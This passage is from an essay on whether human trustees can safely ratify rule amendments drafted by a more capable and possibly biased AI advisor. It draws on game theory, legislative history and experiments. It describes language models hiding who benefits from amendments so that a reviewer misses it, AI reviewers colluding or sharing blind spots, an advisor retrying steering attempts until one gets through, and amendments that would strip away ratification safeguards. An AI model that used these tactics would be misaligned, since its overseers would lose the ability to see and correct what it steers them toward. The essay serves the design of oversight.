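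An advisor that knows more than Ana can also make her current rules look worse than they are. If it convinced her that she needs twelve hours of briefing, her current seven would seem five too few, and she would accept up to seventeen, which is no further from twelve. Whether this would work depends on whether she should believe the advisor.

### What a biased advisor can credibly say

As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out, an adviser who wants to intervene in a foreign war will tell the president that the conflict is very serious, not that he simply likes intervening. A president who knows the adviser's leanings will discount what he says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can then get through.

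Suppose Ana is deciding what share of her study time to spend on farm animals. The right share for her purposes is between 0 and 1, and as far as she knows, every value is equally likely. The advisor knows the right share but is biased toward a share 0.1 higher. Ana knows about this bias, can't check what the advisor says, and will set the share herself.

If she believed any figure the advisor gave, the advisor would say 0.6 when the right share was 0.5. Since she knows this, she would subtract 0.1. The advisor would then add 0.2, she would subtract 0.2, and so on. She therefore can't trust exact figures from the advisor, even though the two want nearly the same thing.

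Ana can believe vaguer advice. Suppose the advisor says "low" if the right share is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. When Ana hears "low", her best choice is the middle of that range, 0.15. When she hears "high", it is 0.65. If the right share is 0.2, the advisor wants her to choose 0.3. Saying "low" would leave her choice 0.15 below that, and saying "high" would put it 0.35 above. The advisor therefore tells the truth, because its only possible lie would push her too far. The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because, when the right share is exactly 0.3, the advisor wants her to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

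Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a general equation for these dividing lines. With two messages and a bias of *b*, the line falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. As the bias grows, "low" covers fewer cases, and at 0.25 it covers none. The advisor would then say "high" every time, and Ana would learn nothing. Three messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.08, so an advisor with a bias of 0.1 can use at most two.

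In this example, Ana does worse by keeping the final say. With no advice, she would choose 0.5 and miss the right share by 0.25 on average. If the advisor told her "low" or "high", she would miss by about 0.15. If she let the advisor set the share, she would never miss by more than 0.1. This partly supports Bentham's Bulldog's complaint that people who can veto a better player's moves will play worse. But it holds only if Ana knows that the advisor's bias is small. If the bias were 0.5, handing over the decision would be worse than choosing 0.5 without advice.

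The trustees don't know how biased their advisor is. If they think it has no bias when the bias is 0.1, they will follow its exact figures and get the result its bias favors every time. They can also make the opposite mistake and ignore perfect advice because they think an unbiased advisor is heavily biased.

The trustees may learn more by asking the advisor to compare two options than by asking how good one of them is. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants a customer to buy one but doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and the customer then buys two thirds of the time instead of half. Similarly, an advisor that only wanted the trustees to approve something could credibly tell them which of two amendments would serve them better. Wolitzky doubts that such advice is robust, though, because even a slight preference for one option might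 determine what the seller says. An advisor that favours a particular conclusion will usually favour one of the amendments too, so its comparison may not be credible.

This applies only to claims the trustees can't verify. They can count hours and read a rule's text themselves, but they have a much harder time checking predictions about where a rule will lead their thinking, and those predictions are the main reason for having the advisor.

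### Small amendments to a large bill

Legislatures are a good place to look for evidence on this because a long bill can attract hundreds of small amendments. The political scientist Amy McKay compared 564 amendments that US senators offered in committee, during work on the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act of 2010, with written requests from 866 interest groups. She was looking for "microlegislation", small provisions that could benefit a particular group. The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* reports that she matched requests to amendments partly by using plagiarism detection software.

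*Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) found that a group's predicted chance of getting an amendment it wanted rose from 7% to 26% with campaign contributions. If a group or one of its lobbyists held a fundraiser for a senator, the odds that the senator offered something the group had requested were at least three and a half times as high. Contributions were more closely tied to results at the amendment stage than in floor debates and votes, which are more public. They also mattered more when legislators had no strong preference of their own. The paper argues that money works best when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity.

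These findings fit the idea that influence concentrates where few people are looking. They are weaker evidence that ratifiers fail to understand what they approve. A senator who does a donor a favour may know what the amendment does, and groups may give money to senators who already agree with them. Most of the innocuous-looking phrases linked to special interest money never got into the bill, so slipping a phrase into a draft does not guarantee that it becomes law.

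The trustees' advisor doesn't need to pay anyone to propose its amendments, because it drafts them all. The trustees also have no press or opposition party to examine the dull ones, but they have far fewer rules to watch than a senator does.

### Language models as lobbyists

Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, tested more directly whether a reviewer can tell whom an amendment is meant to help. They matched 936 bills from the US Congress with companies the bills might affect, making 4,439 pairs. For each pair, one language model drafted amendments that would benefit the company while hiding the benefit. A second model judged which of the companies paired with that bill, usually four or five, stood to gain most from the amendments. If it picked the right company, the first model received the second model's criticisms and revised the amendments,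 up to twice.

When the same model filled both roles, the reviewer identified the company from the first draft between 43% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. After two revisions, it did so between 21% and 41% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 21% of the time. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

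| Drafting model | Reviewing model | Company identified, first draft | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 45% | 31% |
| 14 billion | 14 billion | 61% | 36% |
| 72 billion | 72 billion | 84% | 41% |
| 7 billion | 72 billion | 86% | 71% |
| 14 billion | 72 billion | 75% | 48% |

The largest model was the best at both reviewing first drafts and improving its own. The company lost relatively little when the model revised its amendments. The share of intended benefits they delivered fell from 96% to 84% by automatic scoring, and human evaluators who checked a sample largely agreed with the scores.

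The last two rows matter most for premise 4. The largest model still caught the smallest one 71% of the time after two revisions, compared with 31% when the smallest model reviewed its own drafts. This suggests detection depends on how the reviewer's ability compares with the drafter's, although one model from another family did about equally well against the stronger reviewer. The trustees are at a disadvantage because their advisor is more capable than they are.

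The fall in detection overstates how much the drafting improved. A trial ended as soon as the reviewer picked the wrong company, so the drafter had up to three chances and needed to succeed only once. Some drafts would have got through on the second or third attempt even if they were no better disguised. But real ratifiers face the same problem if a proposer can keep resubmitting an amendment they have refused.

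In other ways the reviewer had an easier job than the trustees would. It was told that someone stood to benefit and given a short list of suspects, whereas the trustees don't know whether their advisor prefers any conclusion. Dogra and colleagues also told the drafting model to be deceptive, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would do this unprompted. They didn't test whether people could spot the beneficiary. The models are now far out of date, and today's would probably be much better at both drafting and reviewing, but these results don't show which has improved more.

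### Defending a position one never took

A Swedish experiment gives some reason to doubt that the trustees could protect themselves by approving only what they can explain and defend. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Half rated their agreement with general moral principles and half with statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

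When people turned over the first page on the rigged clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and came away, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

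Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original views judged that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given a strong answer, but they still missed about a third of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

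Psychologists call this choice blindness. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that people's political views could shift lastingly after they accepted a false account of their earlier answers and made up reasons for it.

An advisor that keeps the minutes could take advantage of this. Suppose Ana agreed last month to hear objections before forming a view, but the advisor's summary records that she agreed to hear them afterwards. If she accepts the summary, she may give good reasons for forming a view first and vote for an amendment that makes this order permanent. Her ability to defend the amendment would then be poor evidence that it reflects what she thinks.

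But this was a short survey, the people in the park had no reason to suspect a trick, and nothing depended on their answers. The trustees could guard against this danger by keeping their own signed copy of everything they agree to and comparing texts before each vote. That would catch a change in what they had said, though it would not help them see what a rule will do.

People can also be swayed by advice they know comes from an AI. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people ChatGPT's advice on trolley problems, some of it in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and some against. Participants' judgments moved towards the advice they had read, even if they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated its influence. The experiment tested brief advice about a verdict, not proposals to change the rules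 of a longer discussion, but it suggests that telling the trustees which drafts come from the advisor will not make them immune to its influence.

### AI drafting in government

Some lawmakers already use AI to help write laws. In 2023, the US congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT. The practice has since spread, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The Trump administration was reportedly planning to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini, and Virginia's then governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use a system from Vulcan Technologies in a drive to cut regulation by a third. McQue found no rules that limit the use of AI to write laws or require a human to draft them.

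In most of these cases, AI has less power than the trustees' advisor. Politicians decide what they want to change, several people can edit the draft, and other members can propose alternatives. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, uses language models to summarise bills, do research and suggest revisions, but says she then checks the results with another person.

Her account also shows how help with research can influence a legislator's agenda. She asked an AI tool how other states protect the data they hold. The answer drew her attention to a type of law she hadn't been working on, and she later introduced a bill based on California's version. There is no sign that the tool had a preference, and she consulted a campaign group before going ahead. Still, a tool that chooses which examples a legislator sees can affect what she proposes, and nobody reviewing the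 final text would notice the examples the tool left out.

Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists using AI to draft amendments that might reach a bill without a thorough legal review, though she didn't know of any case where this had happened. She is also seriously concerned that AI companies might shape their models' drafts to suit their own interests, since legislators use those models while deciding how to regulate the companies. These are only warnings so far, and the evidence in this area is mostly about how widely people use the tools.

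### Refusing whatever one does not understand

The obvious reply to premise 4 is that ratifiers can refuse whatever they don't understand. The current rules then stay in force, and the advisor gains nothing. It may explain the amendment better and try again, which is what the trustees would want from an honest advisor.

How much the trustees lose by approving only amendments they understand depends on the amendments they refuse. Suppose the advisor drafts 100 amendments. Eighty would each improve the trustees' reflection by one unit, and twenty would make it worse. The trustees can work out the effects of thirty, of which 24 are good and six are bad. If they approve only those 24, they gain 24 units. The other seventy include 56 good amendments and fourteen bad ones. Approving all seventy as well would leave the trustees better off only if the bad ones did less than four units of harm each,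 on average.

So refusing the amendments they can't follow protects the trustees from bad ones, but it also means giving up the 56 good ones. Refusal is worthwhile if a bad amendment could do great harm, and especially if the advisor might be steering, because it would then choose bad amendments that reinforce each other. But the trustees give up more as the advisor improves. If it became so sophisticated that they could follow only ten amendments in a hundred, they would have to turn down most of the help they wanted it for.

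Better explanations can help, but they come from the same advisor. The trustees can check whether its reasoning is consistent and whether its sources exist. When an explanation depends on a prediction they can't check, though, they have the same problem as Ana, because a biased advisor's assurance gives them little information.

The policy also depends on the trustees knowing when they don't understand something. The two-page limit would have passed easily, because its wording was clear, its purpose was sensible, and any of the three could have explained it to a stranger. But nothing in it would have prompted them to ask how it would affect the case for later generations. Refusing obscure amendments may even encourage the advisor to look for simple ones whose effects are hard to foresee.

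It also doesn't stop the advisor from choosing which good amendments to propose, as the advisor could with Ana's five sets of rules. If 12 of the 24 good amendments helped its favourite cause, the advisor could propose only those, and the trustees would have no reason to refuse any of them.

Even with these gaps, refusing is a reasonable default for people whose current rules work tolerably well and whose decision can wait. It is much less attractive if the current rules are bad. In the example of Ana's briefings, refusing would leave her with seven hours when she wanted ten. A good baseline therefore leaves the advisor less to bargain with and makes refusing easier.

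Voters in referendums face a similar choice, since they usually know more about current policy than about its proposed replacement and may not know what the proposer wants. Lupia (1992) models such votes with both kinds of uncertainty and with credible endorsements from others. An endorsement can help a voter who has no time to study a proposal, if she knows enough about the endorser's interests. Chloe might not be able to predict what a page limit will do, but she could ask a philosopher who has spent years defending the interests of later generations. An AI of the trustees' own might do this faster, if they had good reason to think it didn't share the advisor's bias.

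## Separating who proposes amendments from who ratifies them

The trustees already leave the drafting of amendments to the advisor and keep the voting for themselves. Political writers have recommended this division for centuries, often because a few people have more foresight than the rest but nobody wants to give them the final say. It stops the advisor from changing a rule on its own, but how much else it prevents depends on details that the classic arguments mostly took for granted.

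### The girls and the cake

In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), James Harrington bases his theory of government on two girls who have to share a cake. One divides it and the other chooses a piece. The first girl cuts it evenly because otherwise the second would take the larger piece. Harrington thought that dividing and choosing were "the whole mystery of a commonwealth".

Harrington then imagines twenty men founding a state. About six will prove wiser than the rest, and the other fourteen will learn things they had never thought of by hearing the six argue. Harrington would make the six a senate that debates and proposes, and let the fourteen decide. If the senate also decided, it would be like a girl who both cuts the cake and chooses first, and who might as well keep all of it. Harrington accepts that the six are wise but doubts that their interests match everyone else's. He applies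 the rule even to a perfect proposer. On his reading of the Bible, the people of Israel had to confirm the laws that God proposed.

The girls' method works for two reasons, and neither applies to the trustees. First, the girl who chooses can see which piece is larger, but the trustees often can't see what an amendment will do. Second, the girl who divides has to eat whatever the other leaves. The trustees choose between the advisor's amendment and the current rules, so the advisor only has to offer an amendment they slightly prefer, which is how it could get thirteen hours of briefing from Ana when she wanted ten.

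Asking the advisor for two versions of each amendment wouldn't give it the incentive that Harrington's girl has to cut the cake evenly. She gets the piece the other girl leaves, but the advisor doesn't get stuck with the version the trustees reject, so it could write both to suit its favourite cause. Harrington's senators also have two reasons to be fair that the advisor lacks, because the people elect them and they have to live under the laws they propose.

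### A lawgiver with no right to legislate

The lawgiver in Rousseau's *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), is closer to the advisor because he comes from outside. Rousseau says that finding the best rules for a society would take a superior intelligence that understood all human passions without feeling any of them, and whose happiness didn't depend on ours. But he thinks whoever drafts the laws should have no right to enact them. Many Greek cities asked foreigners to write their laws, and Lycurgus gave up his throne before giving Sparta its laws. The decemvirs, who drew up laws for Rome, told the people that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent.

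Rousseau's practical reason for separating the two roles is that a drafter who also held power would write laws that served his own aims. He also thinks nobody can be sure that one person's will agrees with the general will until the people have voted on it freely.

Rousseau then raises a problem that he doesn't really solve. People can't appreciate the reasons for good laws until they have lived under them, so they would have to be "before law what they should become by means of law". The lawgiver can't use force or reasoning, so he has to persuade them "without convincing". Rousseau says lawgivers have usually done this by claiming that their laws came from the gods.

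If the advisor could win votes this way, the trustees' right to refuse would offer little protection. Rousseau replies that anyone can fake an oracle, but only wisdom makes laws last. Durability is a poor test of a reflection procedure's rules, because those rules shape the opinions of the people who later judge them. Ana was content after she had eliminated her time for hearing objections, and her new rules might have lasted for years.

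### Article V

The US Constitution has separated proposing from ratifying since 1789. Under Article V, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of each house, and the amendment takes effect if three quarters of the states ratify it. According to *Article V* (2022) in the official Constitution Annotated, Congress has proposed 33 amendments and the states have ratified 27.

The six failures show that the states can reject amendments. But the figures leave out every amendment that Congress never proposed, and some delegates at the Constitutional Convention worried about those. In *Saturday, September 15*, his notes on one of the last debates of 1787, James Madison records George Mason's objection to the draft, which let the states ask for amendments but let only Congress propose them. Mason said that if the government became oppressive, the people would never get the right amendments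 from it. The delegates agreed without dissent that Congress must also call a convention to propose amendments if two thirds of the states ask for one.

According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, none of the 27 amendments to the US Constitution was proposed by a convention. This suggests that people may rarely use a right to propose changes if doing so takes a great deal of effort. The convention route isn't necessarily useless, though, since the threat of a convention could have influenced Congress.

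Separation guarantees that no amendment takes effect unless the ratifiers approve it, so the advisor can't pass one that two of the three trustees oppose when they vote. But the advisor still chooses what they vote on and knows more than they do about the effects each rule will have. Premises 3 and 4 rely on those two advantages, so separation, which removes neither, does little to prevent steering.

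### Four ways to divide the work

The trustees could divide the work in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what comes to a vote | Who foresees the effects best | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI proposes and people ratify | The AI | The AI | A right to make counter-proposals |
| People propose and an AI only analyses | The people | The AI | The same questions about every draft |
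| Several AIs propose in competition | The AIs | The AIs, which may expose each other | AIs with opposed aims |
| A second AI reviews for the ratifiers | The first AI | Both AIs | A reviewer that the proposer neither chose nor trained |

**An AI proposes and people ratify.** This is the trustees' present arrangement, and a right to make counter-proposals would improve it a good deal. In the example with four rule sets, the advisor led the trustees from z to w, although all three preferred z. Suppose Ana can make the last proposal. If w is in force by then, she will propose going back to z, and everyone will agree. If x is in force, she will again propose z, and Chloe will support her. The result is never w, whichever trustee goes last and whichever rules are in force. The order of proposals still matters because the trustees disagree about z, y and x, but the advisor can no longer lead them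 to rules they all dislike.

Harrington opposed letting the people who vote on proposals also debate them. He blamed this practice for the ruin of Athens, and he thought Sparta lasted because its people only voted. The American delegates had a similar argument about the Constitution. Edmund Randolph wanted to let the states propose changes for a second convention to decide on, and Mason agreed that it was wrong to tell the people to "take this or nothing". Charles Pinckney replied that the states would never agree on a plan, and every state voted against Randolph's motion. Pinckney had a point about thirteen states whose delegates took weeks to assemble, but three people who meet regularly can consider a few alternatives without much trouble.

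Counter-proposals wouldn't have stopped the two-page limit, though. None of the trustees saw anything wrong with it, so none would have offered an alternative.

**People propose and an AI only analyses.** If the trustees write the amendments themselves and the AI only predicts their effects, the AI can't introduce a rule that nobody asked for. It can still influence which of the trustees' drafts pass by dwelling on a draft's drawbacks.

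The main drawback is that the trustees miss amendments they would never have thought of themselves, which may well be the most valuable ones. Analysing is also hard to separate from proposing. If Ben asks how to fix a flawed draft, any useful answer is a proposal. The trustees could limit this by asking the AI the same questions about every draft, such as which cause it would help and what it would make them less likely to read. A fixed list would also make it harder for the AI to defeat certain drafts by examining only those.

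**Several AIs propose in competition.** Suppose Ana has seven hours of briefing a month, wants ten, and will accept up to thirteen. She then gets a second advisor, which wants her to have as few hours as possible. If the first advisor offers thirteen, the second can beat it by offering eight. The first then has to offer something closer to ten, such as eleven, and the second can reply with nine and a half. They can keep outbidding each other until they reach the ten hours Ana wants.

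If the second advisor also aimed for more briefing time, it would have no reason to stop the first one from winning with thirteen, and Ana would gain nothing from having two. So the trustees need proposers that have different goals, not just more proposers. Rivals can also help with premise 4, because an AI that favours later generations would have good reason to tell Chloe what the two-page limit would do to her cause.

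**A second AI reviews for the ratifiers.** The reviewer can tell the trustees what the proposer left out, though it doesn't change who decides what comes to a vote. In the United States, the Office of the Federal Register, which is separate from Congress, does a modest version of this job. After Congress proposes an amendment, the office prepares an information package for the states that includes "red-line" copies of the text. The package protects the states from a misleading account of the wording, but it doesn't include a forecast of the amendment's effects, which the trustees would need most.

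The trustees should choose the reviewer themselves, and it shouldn't depend on the proposer for training or information. It also has to be capable enough to catch hidden benefits, which Dogra and colleagues' largest model did much more often than their smallest. A good reviewer will gain influence of its own. If the trustees refuse everything it flags, it has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, over refusals. This is less dangerous than real authority over amendments because it can only keep the current rules in place, but a reviewer that preferred the current rules for their results could use it to steer moral reflection.

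The trustees can combine these arrangements. Two rival proposers, a reviewer and a right to make counter-proposals would address most of the problems described so far, but would require a lot more reading.

### Drexler's division of roles

The engineer Eric Drexler has developed the most general version of this idea for AI. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), he argues that people can use very capable AI safely without trusting any single system, provided they split large tasks into four roles. Competing models propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, advised by AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and other systems monitor the work and report back.

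In an earlier essay on "open agencies", Drexler points out that this separation divides roles and not competence, so a reviewer can be as capable as the proposer it reviews. The trustees therefore don't have to check a brilliant advisor with a mediocre critic.

The AIs might collude. Drexler first answered this worry at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and the newer article adapts that discussion. He thinks collusion is easier when the actors are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can keep the scheme going after one of them defects. So he recommends using many diverse systems with conflicting objectives, limiting the channels between them, and including critics any one of which could expose the rest.

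The trustees could meet some of these conditions easily. They could forbid the proposer and the reviewers to exchange anything except the drafts, and they could take an objection seriously even if only one reviewer raises it. Repetition is harder to avoid, since reflection may take months and involve dozens of amendments. Drexler's solution is to use fixed models that retain nothing from earlier problems. But a reviewer with no memory can't detect that the last six amendments all reduced the time given to the same cause, so somebody else would have to keep track of that.

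A sceptic could say that separating these roles won't work for systems much more capable than people. Two AIs that would both gain by cooperating may be able to predict each other well enough to do so without communicating, even if their aims are opposed. Suppose one advisor favours farm animals and the other favours later generations. Both would gain from amendments that made the case for the poor look weaker, and neither would have much reason to warn Ana. She would need another advisor that favoured the poor, and the trustees would need more advisors if there were more causes to consider.

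Drexler's case seems strong for systems that answer a single, limited question and keep no memory of it, but weaker for a few systems that work with the same three people for a year. He shows that collusion isn't inevitable and that people can design systems to make it harder. However, reviewers can fail together without colluding if they make the same mistakes.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

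Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of steering amendments. If the trustees use three such reviewers whose errors are independent, the chance that all three miss an amendment is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they catch 93.6%. If the three reviewers are identical, they all miss the same amendments and together still catch only 60%.

Real reviewers will probably be somewhere in between. Suppose 30% of steering amendments work in a way that none of the three reviewers can recognise, perhaps because all three learned to regard shorter documents as better. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, so it must catch about 86% of the rest. If their errors on the rest are independent, the three together catch 69.8% of all steering amendments. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could not raise this above 70%.

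Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of good amendments, and that reviewers make these mistakes independently unless they are identical.

| Three reviewers | Steering amendments caught | Good amendments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 60% | 10% |
| Independent, one flag is enough | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Independent, two flags needed | 64.8% | 2.8% |
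| Shared blind spot of 30%, one flag is enough | 69.8% | 27.1% |

If the trustees wait for two reviewers to flag an amendment before examining it more closely, they lose nearly all the benefit of having three. It makes more sense to do so after one flag, even though this will delay over a quarter of good amendments.

These figures assume that the advisor can't predict which flaws the reviewers will miss. If it can, it can write all its steering amendments so that they contain only those flaws, and the reviewers will catch none of them. An advisor trained on the same data as the reviewers might miss the same flaws they do, so its unintentional errors would pass review as easily as deliberate steering.

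Even independent reviewers can't protect the trustees if the advisor faces no penalty for failed attempts. If each steering amendment had a 6.4% chance of getting past all three reviewers, an advisor that tried ten different ones would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. In a clear case of steering, the trustees could replace the advisor, or at least suspend its right to propose amendments.

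They can also test a panel for shared blind spots before relying on it. They could have someone write 100 amendments with hidden effects, mix them with ordinary ones, and record which of the hidden effects each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 40 and their errors are independent, they should miss about 16 of the same ones. If they miss nearly 40 of the same ones, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. The test covers only the tricks its author can think of, so a small overlap doesn't prove that the reviewers are different enough.

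The AIs most capable of following the advisor's reasoning will often be those that its own company made by similar methods, so they may share its blind spots. An AI from another developer may have different blind spots but understand less of its reasoning. The trustees would probably do best with one reviewer of each kind, since the two kinds fail in different ways.

### Language models that govern themselves

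Several recent experiments let language models propose and vote on their own rules. These experiments give some indication of how models behave in both roles, but none pairs a more capable proposer with human ratifiers.

*NomicLaw* compared groups of identical models with mixed groups, using ten open models and four legal dilemmas about AI. Each dilemma had five rounds of proposals and votes. In groups with five copies of one model, agents often voted for their own proposals. Llama 2 did so 87% of the time and Qwen 3 did so 74% of the time. In groups of ten different models, no model voted for its own proposals more than 44% of the time.

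So the mix of models seems to affect how they vote. But the mixed groups were also twice as large, so an agent voting at random would be half as likely to pick its own proposal. Also, if every agent voted for its own proposal, each got five points, half the reward for winning, and identical models may settle on that more easily. Mixing models also had a drawback, since a quarter of the rounds in mixed groups ended without a winner.

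A second experiment bears on whether the people who live under rules should write them. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) put six agents, all running the same OpenAI model, in three simulated environments. In some runs, the agents started with a blank constitution, and every ten turns each could propose up to two amendments for a majority vote. In others, they had to follow a constitution that an automated search had found beforehand by trying many versions. A third set had no constitution. The 180 runs were scored for productivity, survival and lack of conflict, with a maximum of about 0.60.

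One environment was a game in which agents could keep their tokens or put them in a shared pool, which grew by half before being split equally among everyone. The outside constitution scored 0.472 in this game, compared with 0.376 for the agents' own rules. Under the outside constitution, which a search had produced, agents should contribute everything and pay to punish anyone who didn't. The self-governing agents never proposed punishment in thirty runs across the three environments.

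The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, which made contributing wasteful. Under the outside constitution, agents were still supposed to contribute everything. The score was 0.477 with that constitution, 0.536 with the agents' own rules, and 0.513 with no constitution.

The search is a bit like an advisor whose drafts take effect without a vote. It found a useful rule that the agents had missed, but they couldn't drop the rule after it stopped being useful. This fits the usual argument for separation, which is that an outsider can contribute ideas and the participants can refuse them. Niranjani and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which agents start with the outside constitution and can amend it. They didn't test this, so we don't know whether the agents would have ratified a punishment rule that somebody else had proposed.

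The fishery experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* gives a better idea of how models vote on unwelcome proposals. The agents made 2,171 proposals in the main runs and enacted 531. Before each vote, a program tested the proposed law and showed the agents its effects. In 16.9% of proposals, this preview named an agent whom the law would expel, and only 1.6% of those proposals passed.

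A follow-up varied what voters saw of one law that expelled an agent. Eight models cast 2,382 usable ballots. When the law expelled someone immediately, the preview named the victim, and 8% voted for it. When the expulsion would come in a later round, the preview showed no effects, and 55% voted for it. Giving voters the full program instead of a summary lowered support for both versions but didn't close the gap. Two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so most knew what they were approving.

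It may be reasonable to mind a delayed expulsion less, because the crisis that triggers it may never come. But adding a truthful line that named the future victim cut support for the delayed version from 55% to 33%, so the preview itself made a large difference. If human ratifiers respond similarly, an advisor that writes the previews could get a harmful amendment through by delaying its worst effects. The experiment doesn't show whether they do, because all its voters were models.

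### Amendments that would undo the separation

The advisor can also propose changes to the rules that give the trustees their right to ratify. Under some of these changes, the trustees would still vote, but their vote would no longer protect them.

| What changes | Example | Innocent reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ratifies | An AI model of each trustee votes when that trustee is away | Absences no longer cause delays | The advisor has to win over models, which it may understand better than people |
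| What ratifiers see | They read a one-page summary by the advisor in place of the full text | It saves them time | The advisor decides which effects they hear about |
| How long they have | An amendment passes unless someone objects within two days | Minor changes no longer need a meeting | Amendments can pass unread |
| Who reviews | The advisor picks the reviewer | It knows best which AIs are capable | The reviewer may share its blind spots |

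The two-day limit shows how a small change can reverse the original rule. Suppose the advisor submits fifty amendments at once and each takes two hours to check. Three trustees working eight hours a day can check only 24 of them in two days. The other 26 become rules without any trustee checking them, so the advisor has in effect enacted them alone.

Article V leaves some of these powers with the proposer. The Constitution Annotated explains that Congress decides whether state legislatures or special conventions will ratify an amendment, and that since 1917 it has nearly always set a seven-year deadline. Congress has chosen conventions only once, in 1933, for the amendment that ended Prohibition. It may have wanted to bypass the temperance lobby, which was still powerful in the state legislatures. Most convention delegates had pledged to vote for repeal.

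An earlier case went further. Three southern states rejected the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. They ratified it later, after forming new governments at Congress's direction during Reconstruction, which followed the Civil War. Two other states tried to withdraw their approval, but Congress declared the amendment ratified anyway. So a state could reverse a rejection but not an approval. An advisor that could get its amendments treated this way would need to win each vote only once.

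Few people now regret the Fourteenth Amendment, and the new southern governments had a better claim to speak for their people because Black men could vote. Changing who ratifies amendments can therefore make ratification fairer. The trustees might have good reasons to admit new members or shorten a slow process, so not every such amendment is an attack.

The trustees could instead bar the advisor from proposing changes to the ratification process. They would draft any amendment about who ratifies, what the ratifiers see, how long they have or who reviews, and the AI would only analyse the draft. The trustees would give up little, since these rules are few and easier to understand than rules about how to weigh moral theories. The restriction would also need protection from amendment, or the advisor could begin by proposing to remove it.

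Rousseau would also have ruled out the kind of open handover Bentham's Bulldog recommends, because he thought a people could not give up the right to make its own laws even if it wanted to. His argument relies on his theory of the general will, which the trustees needn't accept. But an amendment that let the advisor ratify its own proposals could be the last one that needed the trustees' approval, so they would want advice on it from someone other than the advisor.

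## Judging the amendments together instead of one at a time

A reviewer who judges amendments one at a time can approve every step of a series that is bad overall, so someone has to keep track of their combined effect. Cumulative review means judging all the amendments since the baseline as if they were a single proposal.

In the simplest version, the trustees amend their rules as often as they like, then hold a final vote between the amended rules and the original ones. If the amended rules lose, the original ones come back into force.

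### A last vote against the original rules

In the example with four rule sets, the advisor led the trustees from z through y and x to w. The table shows how y, x and w would each do against z in a final vote.

| Surviving rules | Ana votes for | Ben votes for | Chloe votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | z | y | y | y wins, 2 to 1 |
| x | z | x | z | z returns, 2 to 1 |
| w | z | z | z | z returns, 3 to 0 |

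Only y beats the baseline, so the advisor can get no further than y. If it went on to w, all three trustees would vote to restore z, which the advisor likes least. Its best plan is to stop at y and settle for one hour of briefing instead of three. The trustees don't need foresight for this to work, because nothing follows the last vote and each can pick the better rules.

This is little comfort to Ana, who likes y least of all. A last vote blocks results that a majority would have refused at the start, but it doesn't protect a minority from a majority that gains from the result. The same is true when the advisor can divide the thirty hours by the minute. Without a last vote, it ended up with 1,797 of the 1,800 minutes. To win a last vote, the surviving rules must give at least two trustees more than the 600 minutes each began with. That takes at least 1,202 minutes and leaves the advisor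 no more than 598. The last vote cuts the advisor's gains by two thirds, but the advisor can still end up with almost ten hours, all taken from one trustee.

The vote also has to come last. Ana and Chloe both preferred z to w, but with two more votes to follow, they were willing to approve w over z in a direct vote because refusing would have led to x. Earlier reviews can still help trustees who haven't noticed where the amendments are leading.

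Resetting the baseline removes the protection altogether. Ali and colleagues point out that some legislatures put an amended bill to a final vote against the original policy. Their result on agenda power still applies if the legislature can take up several such bills in turn, each starting from the policy the previous one left in place. In the trustees' case, y would beat z in the first review. If y then became the baseline, x would beat it in the second review, and w, the advisor's favourite set of rules, would beat x in the third, even though all three reviews were honest. The advisor could easily present each reset as routine, since comparing the rules with a version that nobody has used for a year seems pointless.

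If the trustees hold a last vote after reflecting under w for six months, restoring z means redoing much of the work, and they may keep w just to avoid that. They could settle all the rules before they start reflecting, but then they couldn't use what they learned to improve the rules. They might do better to keep good records, so they only have to repeat the parts the amendments affected.

### Ordinary rules that are harmful together

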